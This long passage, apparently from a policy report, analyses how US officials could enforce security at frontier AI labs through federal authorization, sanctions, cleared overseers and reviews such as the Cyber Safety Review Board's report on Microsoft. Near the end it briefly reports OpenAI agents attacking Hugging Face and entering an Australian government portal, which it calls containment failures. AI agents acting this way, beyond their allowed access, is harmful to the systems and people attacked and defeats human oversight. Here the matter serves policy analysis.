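An official would place the developer in one of three tiers, based on how agencies would use its model and how sensitive their data was. The developer would then write a security plan, and an accredited outside assessor would test its defences. If the results were good enough, agencies could buy the model for a set period, perhaps two years, during which the developer would scan for weaknesses and report incidents. Models that handled Secret or Top Secret data would have to meet the strictest of RAND's five security levels.

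The tiers depend on how much damage tampering with the model during its development could cause, so the scheme would cover the build system. Existing approvals offer less assurance because, as Mitch and colleagues point out, developers can provide models to agencies through approved cloud services without applying the full set of controls to their own development systems.

A developer that fell short would first have to write a corrective plan. If it didn't carry out the plan, officials could suspend its authorization, which would bar it from new federal work, and then revoke the authorization entirely. They could also alert other agencies that used its models. None of these steps requires publicity, so secrecy would weaken this regime less than the other two that Mitch and colleagues propose.

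The scheme's weakness is that developers could stay out of it by forgoing federal business, and some that joined might accept only the lowest tier, which has few obligations. Officials would also have to keep the requirements modest, because strict ones would drive developers away and leave agencies without their models. Mitch and colleagues rate the scheme "medium" for both security and likely compliance, and government-enforced standards "high" for both. These ratings are judgements about regimes that don't exist yet, based on other industries and interviews.

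The value of a lab's federal business limits both what officials can demand and how severely they can punish. If a lab earns $20 million a year in profit from federal customers, it has no financial reason to accept rules that cost it $25 million a year, and officials cannot take away more than $20 million a year by ending its contracts.

### Whether lost business could move a lab

In the earlier cost model, when the chance of detection was 0.3, a private sanction had to cost a lab more than about $67 million to make a $20 million repair worthwhile for the lab. Once officials had found the fault and warned the lab, a sanction just over $20 million was enough.

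The contract that Anthropic won from the Defense Department in July 2025, for example, was worth up to $200 million over two years, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. A lab that loses a contract loses only the profit, because it no longer has to do the work. If profit were 20 percent of the price, losing the full contract would cost the lab $40 million. That is too little to make a calculating lab repair a fault before anyone finds it, but enough to make it act after a warning. Halfway through the contract, only $20 million of profit would remain, which is slightly too little to make the lab act even after a warning, unless it also expected a renewal.

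Anthropic expected a much larger loss when the Defense Department excluded it in 2026 over a dispute unrelated to its defences against spies. It told the court that the full set of restrictions would reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. More than a hundred business customers asked Anthropic about the consequences of dealing with it, and one partner replaced Claude, Anthropic's model, in its work for the Food and Drug Administration. The government answered that Anthropic's revenue had grown in the spring. The judge gave this little weight because she had already blocked the restrictions by then.

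Losses of that size would push almost any lab to comply, but they depended on a public order for defence contractors to stop dealing with Anthropic. Contractors can't follow such an order unless they are told about it. If officials quietly declined to renew a contract, the lab would lose closer to $40 million than to several billion.

Ending a contract also hurts the government. The order against Anthropic allowed up to six months to replace its products, and trade associations said contractors would have to redesign what they sold to the department. Within weeks, the White House was discussing how agencies might use Mythos, a new Anthropic model. A lab that knows officials need its model may doubt their threat to stop buying it.

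Competition makes the threat more believable. MediaPost reported in May that the Pentagon had reached agreements with OpenAI, Microsoft, Nvidia, Amazon Web Services, Oracle and SpaceX. But before moving work from one lab to another, officials would need to check that the second lab's security was better.

### When the penalty helps the thief

Some of the benefits that officials can withhold, most clearly threat briefings, protect the lab from theft. Suppose a theft would cost a lab $100 million and everyone else $1 billion. If officials punish the lab for a missing control by no longer warning it about foreign spies, and the chance of theft rises from 5 to 15 percent, the lab's expected loss goes up by $10 million, which is only half the cost of the repair. The public's expected loss goes up by $100 million.

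With those figures, the public loses ten dollars for each dollar of penalty, however much the risk rises. The lab can also work this out and may conclude that officials are bluffing. It may not notice the penalty, since a company that wasn't expecting a warning can't tell that one was withheld. In the build system example, officials would have to keep quiet about spies who were already inside.

Withdrawing penetration testing would be a poor sanction for similar reasons. Mitch and colleagues note that specialists from the National Security Agency and the federal cybersecurity agency already provide this testing free to defence contractors. A lab with weak defences needs the tests most, and a lab that preferred not to know about its faults might be glad if the tests stopped. Ending help with personnel vetting would make it easier for a foreign intelligence service to place someone on the lab's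 staff.

Officials sometimes have a good reason to restrict briefings. If spies can read a lab's email, a classified warning sent to the lab may reach them and expose the source. Officials can protect the intelligence and still warn the lab by briefing its head of security in a government building.

Facility clearances are a harder case because a lab needs one to earn money from classified work, but its staff may also need it to receive classified warnings. If DCSA revokes the clearance, officials could still warn the lab by giving one-time briefings and writing warnings at a lower classification level, as Hersman recommends for uncleared staff.

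| Benefit | Can officials withdraw it safely? |
|---|---|
| New classified contracts | Yes, if another supplier can do the work |
| Existing contracts | Yes, with time to replace the product |
| Authorization for federal use | Yes, starting with a ban on new work |
| Facility clearance | Only if the lab still receives warnings |
| Threat briefings | No, though officials may change where and how they give them |
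| Penetration testing | No |
| Personnel vetting | No |

The benefits that officials can safely withdraw are mostly commercial, so a lab that sells nothing to the government has little to lose. Officials could attract such a lab by offering it the protective services first, but they could not then threaten to withdraw them.

### Clearances and the courts

Officials who can quietly withhold a benefit can also do so for a bad reason, and American courts offer the least protection when the benefit is a clearance. In the leading case, *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the Navy denied a clearance to a worker at a submarine refit facility, then dismissed him because his job required one. The Supreme Court held that the board hearing federal employees' appeals could review whether the Navy had followed the required procedures, but not whether it was right to deny the clearance.

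The Court reasoned that nobody has a right to a clearance. Granting one means predicting whether a person might reveal secrets, and the justices thought outsiders were badly placed to review that prediction. They left Congress free to provide for a fuller review. The case concerned one worker and an administrative board, but judges have since also applied it to lawsuits. They disagree about how far it blocks claims that an official violated the Constitution, so a lab that thought it had lost its clearance because of its politics would have an uncertain case.

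In April 2025, President Trump used this power against SentinelOne, a cybersecurity firm. He ordered agencies to suspend clearances held by people at the firm while the agencies reviewed whether those clearances were consistent with the national interest. SentinelOne employed Chris Krebs, who had led the federal cybersecurity agency in Trump's first term and rejected his claims that the 2020 election was stolen. The White House accused Krebs of abusing his office to suppress conservative views, but it did not accuse SentinelOne of mishandling secrets. The company said it expected no material effect on its business, and Krebs soon resigned.

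SentinelOne lost little because few of its customers depended on those clearances. A similar order could cost a lab with large classified contracts enough to influence whom it hires and what its staff say in public.

### The Defense Department's dispute with Anthropic

The dispute with Anthropic concerned procurement, so judges could examine the government's reasons more closely. It began in the autumn of 2025, when the Defense Department (now calling itself the Department of War) asked the company to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare and that existing law had not anticipated what AI could do in surveillance. He also offered to help the department move to another supplier.

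On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree or be designated a supply chain risk, a label that lets the department exclude a supplier from sensitive systems. He also said he might use the Defense Production Act to compel the company to provide its services without the restrictions. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February.

The next day, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced the designation on social media. Hegseth added that no company doing business with the military could have commercial dealings with Anthropic. The department completed the paperwork the following week under two statutes, and Anthropic challenged the designation in two courts.

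The government argued that it could not rely on a supplier that claimed a say over lawful military operations. A memorandum by Under Secretary Emil Michael warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during an operation. The government also cited a 2025 incident in which the commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, makes a more moderate case for the department. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and turn down its business, but thinks a supplier of critical AI creates too much uncertainty when it reserves control over lawful uses.

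Anthropic argued that the government was punishing it for speaking publicly about AI safety. It also said it could not do the things that raised concerns in the memorandum. It presented evidence, which the government did not rebut in the California case, that a deployed model does not change and that the company cannot access the model to alter it or shut it down. The department and its cloud providers test each new version before using it.

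### Two courts, two answers

On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She found that the government had retaliated against protected speech, denied the company a fair procedure and misapplied the statute, which addresses covert sabotage by an adversary. She accepted that the department could choose its own suppliers, but found that the measures went much further. They covered agencies with no national security role and private business unrelated to the military.

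Lin also thought the government's conduct contradicted its stated fear. Hegseth's threat to use the Defense Production Act implied that Anthropic was essential to national security. On 4 March, a day after the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei about the contract: "we are very close here".

In April the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, refused to suspend the designation under the second statute while the case continued. It cited the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" during an active military conflict, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 25 September it upheld the designation two to one. The majority found "ample support" for the department's fear that Anthropic might design Claude to block tasks that the department considered authorized, as ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says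 Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports. The majority had no reason to doubt the company's good intentions, but held that this statute did not require a bad motive.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. In her view, a supplier that openly enforces limits on its product does not pose the kind of risk the statute covers, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

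The two rulings are compatible because they interpret different statutes, and the D.C. Circuit majority said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions. The Pentagon may keep removing Claude from its systems and may bar contractors from using it in their work for the department, but the September ruling does not extend to other agencies. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The administration opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree because it has reversed rulings favouring the executive in three major cases since 2018.

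Anthropic could sue partly because the government had announced what it was doing and why. If officials had just stopped offering it contracts, the company would have had no order to challenge and no posts to quote as evidence of motive. Lin noted that the department could enforce Hegseth's ban by "quietly declining" to sign future contracts with companies that ignored it. Withdrawing contracts quietly suits security enforcement because intruders learn nothing from it, but it also makes retaliation harder to prove.

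The dispute could make labs more cautious about a security partnership. Trade associations told the California court that their members feared similar treatment without any findings or procedure, and a lab with that fear might show inspectors less. If officials later withheld a contract over a real security failure, the lab could call it political punishment, and outsiders who couldn't see the file would struggle to decide whom to believe.

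### Safeguards for private sanctions

One of the two statutes in the Anthropic case already contains some useful safeguards. Before excluding a supplier, the secretary must consult procurement officials and state in writing that the exclusion is necessary and that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available. The secretary must also tell committees of Congress which alternatives the department considered and rejected, and why. Hegseth instead sent six identical notices that asserted there were no alternatives and discussed none, so written justifications need a reviewer who can send them back if they are inadequate.

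When officials sanction a lab, the grounds they give should identify the broken commitment, the evidence and the repair that would end the sanction. In the build system example, they could write that on day 30 an inspector submitted a change without a second approval and the system accepted it. That statement contains no intelligence and leaves little room for a political motive.

A chance to reply helps officials avoid mistakes. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that the memorandum rested on a basic misunderstanding of how Claude works, which Anthropic could easily have corrected. The court relied on earlier cases about companies and organisations that the government had labelled security threats. Those cases require the government to first notify the target, disclose the unclassified material it relies on, and let the target answer at least in writing,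 unless it can show a particular need for urgency. The procedure can therefore work even when part of the file is secret. The D.C. Circuit majority considered the missing steps harmless because a reply "would not have affected" the decision, as quoted in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. That reasoning makes the right to reply much weaker when the official has already decided.

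An agreement with the labs could give a lab fourteen days to reply. If classified files were in danger, officials could suspend the lab's access to them immediately and hear its objections afterwards.

A proportionate response would start with the smallest loss likely to make the lab fix the control. Officials might stop awarding new contracts first, end existing ones later, and restore the lab's eligibility as soon as an inspector confirmed that the control worked. They should not extend the penalty to the lab's private customers or withdraw any service that protects the lab from theft.

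Because of *Egan*, a lab cannot count on a court to review the loss of a clearance. Congress could create a review process, or the parties could agree to an appeal panel whose members hold clearances and do not work for the agency that imposed the sanction. The panel would need to read the whole file, including classified material, and have the power to cancel the sanction. It should also see how officials treated other labs with the same fault. If three labs lacked a second approval and only the one that had criticised the administration lost its contracts, the panel would have good reason to suspect retaliation.

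Officials could use these sanctions if the lab left its supervision agreement on day 44. They could tell the lab in writing that it would receive no new classified contracts until its build system required a second approval, and give it two weeks to reply. Meanwhile, they would keep telling its head of security everything they safely could about the intruder.

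## Outside watchdogs who hold clearances

An appeal panel would protect a lab from an unfair sanction, but it wouldn't help when officials fail to impose a warranted one. If the agency lets the lab keep postponing its second approval, neither has a reason to complain. In tripartism, a public interest group would step in, but ordinary campaign groups can't read a classified file. A cleared overseer, meaning a person or body outside both the lab and the agency who is allowed to see the classified record, might take their place.

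Tripartism gives such a group rights that suggest three tests for a cleared overseer: whether it has full information, takes part in decisions, and can challenge them. Secrecy adds two more tests. One is who appoints and pays the overseer, which matters because few people can watch it. The other is whether the overseer is free to tell the public something about its work, because otherwise the public can't judge whether it is doing its job.

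The capture model in Ayres and Braithwaite shows why overseers' independence matters. Suppose a lab saves $20 million by skipping the second approval, and winning over the agency or an overseer costs $8 million each. With one overseer, the lab would spend $16 million to win over both the overseer and the agency, which is less than it saves. Adding a second overseer would bring the total to $24 million, so the lab would do better to make the repair. But if one official can dismiss both overseers, the lab may need to win over only that official, for $8 million.

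Officials could also remove an overseer by revoking their clearance, and after *Egan* the courts might not review that decision. The agency that supervises the labs should therefore have no say over that clearance.

### Committees, inspectors general and court advocates

Scholars of government secrecy usually look to Congress, the courts, and leakers or whistleblowers to stand in for the public. Deeks (2020) argues in *Secrecy Surrogates* that all are weak checks. In the 1970s, after inquiries into the intelligence agencies, Congress created its two intelligence committees, which do much of their work in secret. Deeks thinks legislators lack strong incentives to do this oversight and sometimes lack the experience.

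Lab security could also end up with no committee clearly responsible for overseeing it. The intelligence committees oversee the intelligence agencies, but CAISI is part of the Commerce Department. Those committees could question Clayton about the Super Intelligence Force, since he is also the Director of National Intelligence.

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026, and many have promised to investigate AI companies. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a report that some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against a special AI panel because they wanted to protect their own jurisdictions. Televised hearings probably help a legislator's career more than reviewing classified files does, so this new interest in AI companies may not extend to their defences against spies.

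Inspectors general investigate federal agencies from within. They can read agency files and publish their findings, but they can only recommend changes. The Agriculture Department's inspector general found that 73 of the department's 82 known uses of AI had no authorization to operate, according to ExecutiveGov's *Cybersecurity Bill Seeks Independent Cyber Incident Probe*. That count embarrassed the department but didn't reveal how to break into its systems.

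The Commerce Department's inspector general could similarly check whether CAISI followed up its findings at the labs. But an inspector general would see the labs mainly through CAISI's records, and the president can dismiss most inspectors general. Inspectors general also depend partly on insiders to report problems. In 2019 a whistleblower's complaint about President Trump's call with Ukraine's president reached Congress through an inspector general and led to impeachment hearings. Deeks counts this as a success but says the process seldom works as intended.

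Judges see classified material in some cases, but they often doubt their competence to assess secret programmes and defer to the government. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which approves surveillance in secret, can appoint cleared outside lawyers to argue points that the government's lawyers might not raise. Court review helps only when there is a case, and there is none when a lab and an agency quietly agree to extend a deadline.

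A cleared advocate could still be useful on the appeal panel for sanctions. The lab would argue that the penalty was too harsh and the agency would defend it, so somebody should be able to argue that it was too lenient.

### A privacy board without a quorum

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board is closer to a standing watchdog. It is an independent agency that examines how the government's efforts to prevent terrorism affect privacy and civil liberties. It has no role in lab security, but a similar board could review how officials supervise the labs.

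Early in 2025 President Trump fired the Democratic members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB), which left it without the quorum it needed to operate. According to Brookings' *Why dismantling the PCLOB and CSRB threatens privacy and national security*, the board could not report on Section 702, a major surveillance law, but its staff or the one remaining member still could because that project had begun earlier.

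Congress was due to decide whether to renew Section 702. After repeated deadlocks, it let the law lapse on 12 June 2026. Lau, Frame and Lennett (2026), in *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, expected surveillance to continue until March 2027 under existing approvals. The dismissals show that a president can silence an overseer, even one designated independent by law, just before a decision it was meant to inform, although the board's report might not have changed any votes.

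### The Cyber Safety Review Board and Microsoft

The Cyber Safety Review Board provides the best evidence that an official inquiry can criticise a company over foreign espionage. President Biden created it by executive order in 2021 to review major cyber incidents, loosely modelling it on the board that investigates transport accidents. Its most important case began in May 2023, when a group linked to the Chinese government broke into Microsoft's email service.

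The intruders had a stolen signing key, a secret that Microsoft's systems used to prove that a user had logged in. Microsoft had issued the key in 2016 and meant to retire it in March 2021. With the key and a separate flaw in Microsoft's software, the intruders could open almost any account on the business email service. They read mail at 22 organisations, including the accounts of the Commerce Secretary and the American ambassador to China, and took about 60,000 messages from the State Department alone.

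The State Department noticed first. Its security staff had written an alert, called "Big Yellow Taxi", which used a detailed log that Microsoft sold only with a premium licence. Other victims had not bought the log, so Microsoft had never kept those records for them and could not provide them.

The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) concluded that the intrusion "was preventable and should never have occurred". Twelve people took part in the review: eight federal officials, including the National Security Agency's cybersecurity director, and four people from outside government, including security experts from a bank and from Verizon. They questioned 20 organisations, including Microsoft's competitors and the office that coordinates the intelligence agencies.

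The board named the controls that Microsoft lacked. Microsoft had stopped replacing its keys by hand in 2021 and had no automatic system for replacing them. The board also described what Google, Amazon and Oracle did differently, and noted that at least one large provider already used each control it recommended. This made it hard for Microsoft to argue that better security was impractical. An overseer of six labs could make the same comparison if one lab claimed that requiring a second approval would slow its engineers too much.

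The board also used its access to get the public record corrected. In September 2023, Microsoft published a probable explanation for the theft of the key. It admitted to the board in November that this explanation was inaccurate, but left it online until 12 March 2024, after the board had repeatedly asked when it would issue a correction. Customers could not have pressed Microsoft for a correction, because they did not know what it had told the board.

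The board made public what Microsoft had done while protecting its sources, and many of its footnotes say only "Anonymized" where they would normally identify one. Microsoft had cancelled the stolen key before the board published its findings, so the board could describe the company's failure without helping the intruders use the key again.

The case was easier to review than a secret failure at a lab would be. A victim had discovered the intrusion, and Microsoft had disclosed it a month before the board took it on. The board added an account of who was at fault. If an intrusion were known only through an intelligence source, even announcing a review could reveal that source.

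### What the report changed

The board could not fine Microsoft or order it to do anything (CRN, *Microsoft Slammed By U.S. Board Over Cloud Email Breach*). It relied on publicity, such as Fortune's (2024) report of "shoddy cybersecurity practices" and a lax corporate culture.

Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, then told staff that if they had to choose between security and another priority, "your answer is clear: Do Security". *What's Next for the Cyber Safety Review Board?* (Greene, 2025) credits the board with moving Microsoft to act. Greene is not a neutral judge, because he led the team that drafted the board's founding order and later served on the board. Microsoft had already announced a security initiative in November 2023, and in January 2024 it disclosed another intrusion, by a different foreign state. The board's report probably added to the pressure, but Nadella's message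 doesn't show how much, or whether Microsoft's engineers changed what they did.

The board also recommended that CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, check every year which controls the large cloud providers had in place and publish the results. If a company refused to answer, CISA should publish the refusal. An agreement with the labs could include the same rule, because an intruder would learn very little from hearing that a lab had refused to answer questions.

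### Cooperation and conflicts of interest

Microsoft cooperated fully, but the board could not have compelled it to. Greene proposes limited subpoena powers that require approval from officials outside the board, and expects that companies would cooperate more readily if they knew the powers existed. This extends the "shadow of hierarchy" to information, with the threat of a subpoena encouraging companies to disclose voluntarily just as the threat of binding rules encourages them to regulate themselves.

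Board members with connections to a company often had to withdraw from its case. The board could add experts for a particular review but could not easily give them a vote. This problem would be worse with frontier labs, since many of the people who understand them have worked for one, own shares in one or hope to join one.

The most serious trouble came from the board's ties to government. It sent its recommendations through CISA, which also helps companies during attacks. In late 2024, while CISA was helping telecommunications companies remove a Chinese group called Salt Typhoon, the board opened a review of the same intrusions. Companies feared that the board would learn whatever they told CISA. Greene, then at CISA, spent months assuring them that it would not. He was astonished that companies were more comfortable sharing embarrassing information with criminal investigators and intelligence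 agencies than with CISA.

He now thinks a board should wait until an intrusion is over, and should have no special access to what other agencies learn while responding. Those rules make sense for an inquiry into the past, but someone overseeing an agency's ongoing supervision of labs needs to see the agency's files while a lab's deadline can still be enforced. A lab might worry that such an overseer would publish too much too soon, so the agreement should delay any public account of an individual lab while still letting the overseer see files immediately.

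### The board's dismissal and its possible successors

In January 2025 the Trump administration removed the members of every advisory committee at the Department of Homeland Security, including the Cyber Safety Review Board. The Record's *Trump administration dismisses members of all DHS advisory panels, including CSRB* quotes a departmental memo that described the move as part of "eliminating the misuse of resources". The board had not finished investigating Salt Typhoon, which had entered the networks of at least nine telecommunications companies, and never did. In May, senators asked the department to restore the board, according to the Office of Sen. Warner (2025). By September 2025 the administration had appointed no new members, though it had kept the order that founded the board in force.

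Members of both parties have since proposed replacements. Markey's bill, introduced in September 2026, would create a five-member board. The president would appoint members to five-year terms with Senate confirmation, and no more than three could belong to the same party. The board could subpoena witnesses and would have to publish its findings. It would also study near misses, which could help address missing security controls that no spy has exploited yet.

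However, the board would coordinate with the secretary of commerce, whose department includes CAISI. The bill also might not cover a quiet theft from a lab, because it mainly concerns attacks by AI agents on federal systems or critical infrastructure, according to *New bill would create federal investigative body for AI-driven hacks* (Johnson, 2026).

Two House members, a Republican and a Democrat, introduced the ROOT CAUSE Act in November. The act would create a board to review significant incidents at American organisations, which could include a theft from a lab, and the board would have rules for protecting sensitive material and handling conflicts of interest. But the board would sit inside CISA, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *US Lawmakers Propose CISA Board to Review Major Cyber Incidents*, and Greene thinks the old board's closeness to CISA was perhaps the biggest mistake in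 its design. Both bills will expire when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless they pass first.

Neither proposed board could impose penalties or assign legal liability. That should make companies more willing to talk, which is also why Congress barred regulators from using the threat information firms share to punish them. But the boards would examine incidents, and a lab can leave its build system unprotected for years without an incident.

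### Companies, states and allies

Deeks thinks scholars have overlooked technology companies, state and local governments, and foreign allies as another group of watchdogs. These groups now help the federal government deal with cyberattacks, election interference and terrorism. They often know the targets better than Congress or the courts do, and sometimes own them. Officials who need their help have to share secrets with them and listen to their objections. A company can dispute an intelligence assessment in a closed meeting, and an ally can ask for better evidence. Unlike leakers, they can do this without making any secret public.

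Her argument concerns abuses by the executive branch, such as hiding unlawful acts, poor judgement or bad intelligence. Labs could help check such abuses. If officials blamed an intrusion on the wrong country or demanded a security control that would not stop it, a lab's engineers might be the first to notice. Anthropic's lawsuit against the Defense Department shows that a company will sometimes challenge the government when its business is at stake.

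The argument is weaker when the company is the one that needs checking. If a lab has not installed a promised control, it benefits when officials overlook the failure, and the officials avoid having to explain why they allowed it. The lab's expertise then helps both of them hide it. Another company might do better, such as the firm that hosts the lab's models in its data centres, which could notice poor security and would have its own systems to protect. But many hosts have invested in labs or compete with them, so they would also have reasons to keep quiet about problems or exaggerate them.

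State governments do not have to protect a federal agency's reputation, and some already require labs to report incidents. Deeks found few public examples of states challenging secret federal work on cyber threats, though states had challenged some counterterrorism programmes. A state official would also need a federal clearance to see a lab's classified file.

All these checks last only while the executive branch needs the other party's cooperation, as Deeks herself acknowledges.

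### The dispute over British testing

Britain's AI Security Institute tests new models, and leading American labs have voluntarily given it access to theirs before release. The US president cannot dismiss its staff or cut its budget, an advantage no American overseer has. In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the institute until the American government had tested them.

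*White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity. A senior official said the government wanted to make sure American systems were secure before the labs shared the models with partners. The official said the policy applied to every new frontier model "because they're American companies". Anthropic withheld its Mythos 5.1 model from the UK institute and said it was working with the government to give more partners access as soon as possible.

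The government's reason is plausible. A model good at finding software weaknesses could help whoever gets it first, and each additional tester gives spies another place where they might steal it. Testing in a fixed order also delays the British review without ruling it out. But American officials could now decide when an outside body saw the models, and a British finding that arrives after a model's release can't prevent it.

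The request fits the weakness Deeks identified. The White House wanted British cooperation on many matters, but it did not need Britain's approval for an American company to release a model. The institute's director could still publicly acknowledge that the institute lacked access to Anthropic's new model. A cleared American overseer should also be free to announce that officials or a lab had refused a request, without saying what it was for.

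Greene had suggested putting the staff of a revived review board in the same office that was behind the request. That office's head, Sean Cairncross, was leaving by November after clashing with other officials over AI security, according to Geller (2026), in *National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross leaving the government*. A board there would be separate from CISA but close to the White House and exposed to the same disputes.

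### Auditors and evaluators inside the labs

The lab could show an auditor without a clearance that the second approval was missing, because what it knows about its own build system is unclassified. It is unclear whether the auditor would have reason to look, or whom the auditor could tell.

The September accord lets each company choose its external auditor. The auditor reports to the company's board on how models behave, not on defences against spies. The signatories have also agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and could end up writing the tests their own auditors apply. Crowell & Moring warns that such meetings may raise antitrust concerns, and notes that California has created a process for validating AI auditors. Validation could exclude incompetent auditors, but competent ones would still know that they might lose the contract if they wrote a harsh report.

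The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a discussion draft released by two House members in June 2026, would require the largest developers to undergo outside audits twice a year and report critical incidents to federal regulators. Noncompliance would carry penalties of up to $1 million a day. If those duties covered security against spies, a lab that ignored them for twenty days could be fined $20 million, the cost of a second approval in the earlier example.

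In September 2026 Anthropic promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI said it would match the commitment. An evaluator who is there every day could notice far more than an auditor who visits twice a year. They might see engineers bypassing a control that the lab's written procedures say nobody can bypass. But the evaluators depend on the lab for access, and their contract sets which systems they may examine and what they may publish. The contract could give them more independence by letting them report an urgent security fault to the supervising agency without the lab's consent.

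Outside researchers have already published findings about a failure at a lab. On 26 August 2026, METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, and Redwood Research, which studies how to control them, released reports on the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face. METR found that about 700 agents had joined the attack. The reports gave the public more information than it had received about most containment failures.

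Even so, Johnson reports in his article on Markey's bill that labs control the scope, terms and timing of the access they give to METR and Redwood. Hugging Face had made the attack public before either group published, so OpenAI had an incentive to show that it was being open. A lab whose failure is still secret has much less reason to invite investigators.

Labs also control warnings to victims. OpenAI's agents entered a statistics portal used by Australia's social services agency in June 2026, and the company learned of it in August. Australia's prime minister said OpenAI told the government only on 10 September, in an email to a general inbox. An evaluator who could contact victims directly might have shortened that delay.

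### Designing an overseer

The table compares the candidates on the five tests, treating a part in decisions and the power to challenge them together.

| Overseer | Information | Power over decisions | Independence | Freedom to publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence committees | Wide, if they ask | Laws, budgets and hearings | Strong, but partisan | Limited |
| Inspector general | The agency's files | Recommendations | The president can usually dismiss them | Unclassified reports |
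| Cleared court advocate | One case at a time | Arguments before a judge | The court appoints them | Very little |
| Privacy board | Counterterrorism programmes | Advice | Lost its quorum in 2025 | Reports, with a quorum |
| Cyber Safety Review Board | What companies volunteered, with help from agencies | Recommendations | Dismissed in 2025 | Detailed reports |
| Accord auditor | Controls over models | Reports to the lab's board | The lab hires them | No duty to publish |
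| Embedded evaluator | What the contract allows | What the contract allows | Depends on the lab's consent | What the contract allows |

No candidate does everything that a public interest group does in tripartism. An evaluator inside the lab can see whether the lab keeps its promises, and a cleared overseer can see whether the agency responds when the lab breaks them. It would make sense to have both and let them share what they find. If an evaluator reported a missing control in March and the agency's file first mentioned it in September, the overseer could ask the agency about the six-month gap.

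Congress already has an auditor that the president cannot dismiss, the Government Accountability Office (GAO). The GAO examined the supervision of Silicon Valley Bank, and its cleared staff could review the agency's files on the labs. It would not take part in the negotiations, but it could report to several committees, so one friendly chair could not suppress its findings.

The overseer would not need many staff. Suppose the agency issues 120 findings a year across the six labs and wrongly closes four of them. An overseer who reads the files on 30 findings chosen at random has about a 69 percent chance of seeing at least one of the four. The overseer has to choose the files, because the agency could leave out those four.

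In the public part of the report, the overseer should mainly judge the agency. An intruder learns much less from reading that officials extended two urgent deadlines without a good reason than from reading which labs received the extensions. Officials should have a fixed period to remove classified details, but they should not be able to change the overseer's conclusion.

In the build system example, officials might postpone the public notice due on day 90 because it could alert the intruder. The overseer would read the reason in the file and, a month later, ask whether it still applied. If the intruder had gone and the second approval was still missing, the overseer could press officials to publish the notice. If they refused, it could take the matter to Congress in a closed session. In its next public report, the overseer would state that officials had withheld a notice without justification.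 Reporters would not know which lab was involved, but they could ask the head of the agency why.

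## Cleared employees in labs and agencies

An overseer who samples an agency's files will not find a failure that nobody wrote down. Enforcement depends on what a few agency and lab employees do with the classified record they see every day. The rules that let them read it also restrict whom they may tell.

### What a clearance demands

An applicant for a clearance answers detailed questions about foreign contacts, money, drugs and criminal history, and investigators check the answers. The checks continue for as long as the person holds the clearance. Mitch and colleagues describe continuous vetting, in which the government monitors criminal, financial and terrorism databases for new signs of risk.

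Labs need staff to administer security clearances. OpenAI's job advertisement for a *Personnel Security Specialist* describes someone who manages clearance requests, arranges briefings for employees joining a classified programme, debriefs those who leave, and guides employees through the events they must report to the government.

Under the need-to-know rule, a lab's cleared head of security may read a report on spies in her own build system, but she can't request a similar report about a competitor just out of curiosity.

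She also signs a non-disclosure agreement that binds her for life, unless the government declassifies the information or releases her in writing. If she breaks it, she can lose her clearance and her job, and the government can claim any money she made from the disclosure. Some disclosures are also crimes that carry prison sentences.

### A security chief who may not explain herself

Suppose officials tell a lab's head of security, the only person there with a clearance, that a foreign intelligence service is inside the build system. To remove the intruders, engineers must rebuild the system on clean machines, which will stop all releases for two weeks. When the chief executive asks why, she is not allowed to mention the spies, and even saying "I have a classified reason" would reveal a lot. She also can't tell the engineers what the intruders have touched or explain to the directors why she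 needs money for the rebuild.

Officials may want to exclude the chief executive, even if he has a clearance, because he may be a target himself. In October 2026 the New York Times reported that American intelligence officials had concluded that a woman close to Nvidia's chief executive was a Chinese intelligence asset (Lau et al.).

The head of security can give some instructions without using the intelligence. She can order engineers to add a second approval simply because the lab promised one and never installed it. The rebuild is harder to justify, because a missing approval step is rarely a reason to throw away every machine. A chief executive who knows only about the missing step may think she is overreacting and refuse. If she invents a reason, she deceives the people she reports to, and they may find out when they ask for evidence.

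The lab could prepare for this by giving its head of security standing authority to order a rebuild, up to a set cost, without explaining why. The board could review each use a year later, when officials may be able to say more. This would work only if she used the power rarely. Even then, the chief executive could dismiss her for using it.

A cleared employee can show other people a sanitised warning. In the procedure that Mitch and colleagues propose, a lead agency removes the source from the warning and sends it to the security teams at all the labs. Each team searches its own systems and reports back, even if it finds nothing. The agency combines the answers, removes the labs' names, and gives more detail to any lab that found traces. Since every lab gets the same warning, the warning doesn't reveal which lab the intelligence was about.

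Removing the source from a warning often removes the detail that engineers need most. Suppose the lab has 200 build machines, the intelligence identifies one of them, and an engineer takes half a day to examine each. The search takes half a day if the warning identifies the machine, but 100 working days, or ten days for a team of ten, if the warning is only "check your build systems".

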